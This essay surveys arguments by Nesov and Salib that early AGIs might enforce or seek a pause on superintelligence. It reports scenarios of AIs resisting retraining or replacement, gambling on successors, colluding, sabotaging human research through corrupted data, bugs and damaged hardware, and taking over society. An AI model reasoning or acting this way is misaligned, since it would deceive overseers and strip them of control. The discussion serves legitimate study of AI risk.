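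Another participant proposed that the model might be the person and the character only a projection of it. If Sally writes a character named Dave, the participant argued, she uses almost all the faculties she would use to write about herself, so Dave is Sally pretending. An opponent imagined a brain whose neurons have stopped working and a tiny helper inside it who moves the chemical signals by hand. If the patient then says something intelligent, the intelligence isn't the helper's. In the same way, the opponent argued, Sally might carry out the steps that make up Dave without being Dave. Another commenter thought the difference was one of detail, since a human author lacks the computing resources to make a character complete enough to count as a person.

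The thread didn't settle the matter, but Nesov's argument about successors doesn't depend on it. An AGI that isn't a person could still have reason to fear a superintelligence, as long as it has goals and can see that a stronger AI would frustrate them. It matters more whether those goals belong to the character or to the network. If Sally is the better comparison, a kind character may be a poor guide to what the whole system will decide about a successor.

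Personhood matters more directly to how humans and AGIs treat each other. Nesov hoped that AGIs would regard humans as moral patients, beings whose interests count morally, and thought this recognition "should go both ways". People who want AGIs to consider human interests would be in an awkward position if they refused to consider the AGIs' interests at all.

Control over training is the hardest of Nesov's demands to meet. Human-like characters who had it could try to preserve their own values, which Nesov's view of reflection requires. But developers who gave up that control would lose their main way of correcting a character that turned out badly. They would have to know which characters to trust, and Nesov had said only that human-like AGIs were probably aligned.

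## The 2025 argument that early AGIs would want to delay superintelligence

Nesov's early comments did not explain how AGIs would get anyone to delay superintelligence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which was online by September 2025, gives a rough answer, which is that AGIs might gain enough influence over society to enforce a halt.

### How AGIs could come to enforce a pause

In the post's scenario, AI companies keep recklessly making smarter AGIs, and society keeps handing them control. As the AGIs become smarter and "overall saner than humans", they might take superalignment more seriously and oppose building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. Factions of AGIs might then gain enough influence to establish a lasting pause on building more capable AIs whose alignment is unclear. Superintelligence would still arrive, perhaps decades after it became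 technically possible.

The pause therefore depends on each generation of AGIs understanding the risk better than the last and having more power to act on it, two trends that people usually count as dangers. The AGIs have to become wise and powerful enough before anyone builds a superintelligence, and Nesov doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The post gives two alternatives. Superalignment might be easy enough that the first AGIs soon build a superintelligence aligned with either humanity's interests or their own. Or a reckless enough company, possibly one that AGIs control, might build one without knowing how to make it safe, before even a world full of AGIs can coordinate a pause. The early comments raised the same competitive pressure, and the AGIs' growing influence helps only if the cautious ones can stop every reckless developer.

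A pause could also lead to conflict with humans. The AGIs would not have an overwhelming advantage over people who had AGIs of their own, and they couldn't quickly gain one without taking the extreme risk of building a superintelligence. Nesov expects such a conflict to favour the AGIs because of the advantages of being an AI, even while people elsewhere voluntarily give up control to AGIs. A pause would protect humanity from superintelligence, but it would also prolong the period in which humans and AGIs could seriously hurt each other.

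### Nesov's probabilities and the case for stopping before AGI

In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether Nesov expected permanent disempowerment by default. Nesov answered with rough probabilities, and gave others in September 2025 in a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to ban AI development.

| Outcome | Condition | Nesov's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe | Default path | 2% |
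| Extinction | Default path | 20% |
| A future warped against what people would want on reflection | Default path | 1% |
| Extinction | Current trajectory | 10–30% |
| Permanent disempowerment or extinction | None | 90–95% |
| Permanent disempowerment or extinction | Superintelligence by 2050 | Above 95% |

The estimates for the default path imply about a 77 percent chance of a future in which humanity lives well on very few resources. The unconditional estimate implies a 5 to 10 percent chance of escaping both extinction and disempowerment, compared with 2 percent on the default path. It is presumably higher because it includes futures in which people hold off from building superintelligence.

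Nesov wrote in the September thread that an AGI-led pause would improve humanity's odds, because any later superintelligence would be more likely to be aligned at least with the AGIs. The pause would mainly reduce the risk of extinction. If the AGIs had some regard for people, their superintelligence might too, but AGIs powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause would probably keep most of the universe for themselves.

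For this reason Nesov prefers a pause before AGI, calling it the "only straightforward and predictably effective way to avoid permanent disempowerment". Nesov thinks a sane civilisation would stop even earlier, with weaker AIs and worse hardware, to leave a margin for error. Nesov also describes a way to avoid disempowerment after AGI arrives. Society could devote, say, 80 percent of AGI labour to alignment, so that capabilities never outran the ability to align or contain them, and the AGIs could build institutions robust enough to keep that commitment. But AGIs able to do this could probably also take over, and Nesov thinks the plan is unlikely to work unless they do take over.

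Humanity would lose very little of the universe by waiting. Nesov suggests that it could put off the intelligence explosion for 1,000 years. If the expansion of the universe carries one galaxy out of reach every three years, that delay would lose about 330 of the four billion reachable galaxies, or less than one in ten million. Nesov also argues that a civilisation able to enforce a lasting pause could probably prevent other existential catastrophes in the meantime, since almost all the existential risks on that timescale are of human making. This is plausible but not certain, since large data centres may be easier to police than laboratories that could engineer a pandemic.

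The harm that delay would do to people now alive is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, responding to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Nesov's answer is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can restore them. So few people sign up for it that he doubts many take the argument from life extension seriously. But one reader of the post had turned cryonics down because they doubted that a restored brain would continue their first-person experience. Someone with that doubt could still badly want medicine to advance within their lifetime.

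### Why the argument covers many kinds of values

In another LessWrong exchange, online by early November 2025, Nesov wrote that a pause is useful to early AGIs "for the same reasons as it is for humans". The claim is that a pause is instrumentally useful, meaning that it helps achieve some further goal. A superintelligence with different goals would use the world's resources for other things, which is bad for almost anyone who wants something from the future.

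The argument doesn't require the AGIs to be human-like. On *truepath's shortform*, a LessWrong user asked how recursive self-improvement could be likely if alignment is hard, since an intelligent AI should fear that its improved version would have different goals. Someone replied that a paperclip maximizer would have reason to solve "alignment-with-paperclipping" before improving itself, because a successor that didn't care about paperclips would make fewer of them. Human-like values would still matter for what happened to people during and after the pause.

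Nesov also suggested that developers, if they can direct early AGIs at projects at all, could have them work on policy tools for stopping uncontrolled recursive self-improvement. The AGIs may be easier to direct at this project because it serves their own interests. Nesov thought even half-baked ideas would be worth having just before a rapid takeoff, when the AGIs might be getting hard to direct and starting to act for their own reasons.

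### Salib's version of the argument

Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) makes a similar case at greater length. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, posted a first version in May 2023, more than two years before Nesov's exchange. He applies the standard arguments for fearing AI to an AI that is considering whether to build a better one.

Salib argues that an AI could not align a more capable AI just by copying the reward function that its own developers used, even though being able to copy it might seem like an advantage over humans. Suppose the function rewards an AI for the paperclips that it makes itself. A more capable AI with its own copy of the function would compete with the original for metal. Even if both AIs shared a single function, training could give them different goals. The original might have learned to value bending metal into paperclip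 shapes, rather than paperclips themselves, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that. The successor would then make more paperclips without doing what the original values.

Researchers have seen this kind of error, called goal misgeneralisation, in real systems. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. To pass on its actual goals, an AI would have to find them among billions of parameters, which is much the same problem that human researchers face.

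Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: understanding the risk from a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the risk would do so, at least for a while, and one that could already align its successor would have nothing to fear. Salib expects understanding to come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

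The AIs would also have to act together. Salib suggests they might reveal their plans by showing each other their code, or predict each other's choices because they are copies. There might also be only a few of them at first. To stop humans from continuing, they could corrupt research data, add bugs to code and damage hardware. They would have a further motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

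Salib is more optimistic than Nesov about what a pause would mean for people. In Salib's account, humans and AIs of similar ability would both work on alignment, and humans might solve it first. Nesov's pause comes later, once AGIs have much of the control, so people would have less chance to use the time for themselves. Nesov's argument also doesn't require the AGIs to sabotage anyone's research, because society gives them their influence.

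*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the more usual view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The two views conflict only when improvement puts the AI's goal at risk. Several readers of Salib's argument pointed out that an AI could buy faster processors, run more copies or train narrow tools without changing what it wants. Salib replied that such steps would probably transform its abilities less than riskier changes would. But if these steps gave AGIs a decisive advantage over humans, a pause on new kinds of minds would not keep humans safe from existing AGIs.

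### Whether AGIs would gamble instead

In the 2025 exchange, one commenter agreed that AGIs with their own long-term goals would probably prefer a pause if they were in control. But if humans were in control, the commenter said, the AGIs might gamble on a more powerful successor, thinking it would share their preferences more than humans did and have a better chance of taking over. A reader of Salib's argument reasoned similarly from the AI's point of view, saying they would create a much smarter "child" with a rough, unverifiable version of their values if everything they cared about would otherwise be destroyed.

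Some invented numbers show when this gamble makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that rushing succeeds, meaning that a successor built now takes over and shares the AGI's values. Waiting succeeds only if the AGI's values still count later (chance *c*) and somebody has solved alignment by then (chance *q*), so its chance of success is *c* × *q*. Suppose *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.6. An AGI in a secure position, with *c* = 0.9, should wait, because waiting has a 0.54 chance of success. An AGI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it, with *c* = 0.2, should rush, because waiting has only a 0.12 chance. The two options are equal when *c* is one third.

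Nesov's main reply amounts to saying that *c* would be high, because by that stage the AGIs would be real stakeholders, even if humans were nominally in charge and the AGIs mostly obeyed. Nesov added that this partial loss of human control might be necessary for a pause to succeed, and might not come until the second generation of AGIs or later. In that case, earlier generations would still have a low *c*, and one successful gamble by any of them could end the process before a more secure generation existed.

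Nesov also argued that *p* would be low. Both being AIs is little reason to expect an AGI and its successor to share values, since a system produced by RSI might have very little in common with the first AGIs in its design. If *p* were 0.05, even the insecure AGI in the example should wait. Nesov pointed out that some humans justify rushing in the same way, and expected smarter AGIs to recognize more reliably than humans that rushing is a bad idea for a wide variety of values. The commenter thought the gamble was much more dubious for humans, because a person who loses an argument about AI policy still lives under people with mostly similar values, while an AGI might share very little with the humans in control.

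This means human-like values do matter here. In the example, a future under human control is worth nothing to the AGI, but a human-like AGI might value it half as much as one under its own control. If humans also had a 0.6 chance of solving alignment, that would add 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24 to the insecure AGI's value of waiting, for a total of 0.36, and it should wait even with *p* at 0.2. So AGIs with almost any goals might want a pause once they were secure, but human-like ones would have more reason to accept one before then.

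Delay would also threaten the AGIs' survival less than it threatens the survival of people now alive. Nesov noted that an AI can be preserved cheaply and reliably, while humans would have to depend on cryonics. Future AIs that keep learning on the job may be an exception, because the data that forms an individual's personality could routinely be thrown away. Nesov thought people should watch for this problem. Storage would guarantee only survival, though, and an AGI that expected to spend the pause in an archive would still have little say in what happened afterward.

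### AGIs without a stake of their own

Another commenter in the exchange questioned whether early AGIs would have long-term goals, since they might just aim to carry out their developers' wishes. The commenter thought such an aim would probably be short-sighted, whereas preventing superintelligence is a long-term project. Nesov did not answer this objection. The earlier proposal to direct AGIs to work on a pause addresses it if developers want a pause, because obedient AGIs could help without wanting one themselves, but obedient AGIs would also help developers who want to win a race.

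A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubted that AGIs would care about keeping their present values, as many humans do. An AGI might instead prefer whatever values a smarter entity would hold, so the reader expected that "any AGI worth the name will be accelerationist", meaning in favour of faster progress. Nesov did not reply to this either. Such an AGI would have no alignment problem to solve, since it would be content with almost any successor. Pretraining on human writing gives some reason to expect AGIs to be more attached to their values than that, but the argument then depends again on AGIs being human-like. Selection could also favour accelerationist AGIs. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves recursively might be the ones that don't care about retaining their values.

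### Evidence from 2026

AIs now do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. One LessWrong commenter noted that developers had already used earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help make later ones, though people still debate how much such models act on their own intentions. The commenter expected that if AIs become smart enough to improve themselves, their developers will have them do it.

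So far the three abilities seem to be arriving in the order Salib expected. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain the standard arguments for AI risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Models now help improve AI and alignment is still unsolved, but progress has not levelled off. These models don't refute Salib's prediction, which is about AIs that can do the full range of human mental work and can get their way. But they suggest that an AI can understand the argument and still help build its successor when its developers ask.

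That fits the objection about obedient AGIs better than it fits Salib's picture of early refusal. It is less of a problem for Nesov, who expects companies to continue recklessly until AGIs have enough power to stop them, which current models do not have.

There is little direct evidence of how models regard stronger successors or a pause. GPT-4 could explain the argument, but that does not show it would act on it. A model that spoke in favour of a pause might only be repeating what people have written about AI risk, or what its developers had trained it to say. Its willingness to help build a successor is also hard to interpret, since an AI that wanted to delay that successor might quietly add bugs, as in Salib's scenario. Better evidence would be what a model does when it believes its decision will determine whether a more capable one gets built.
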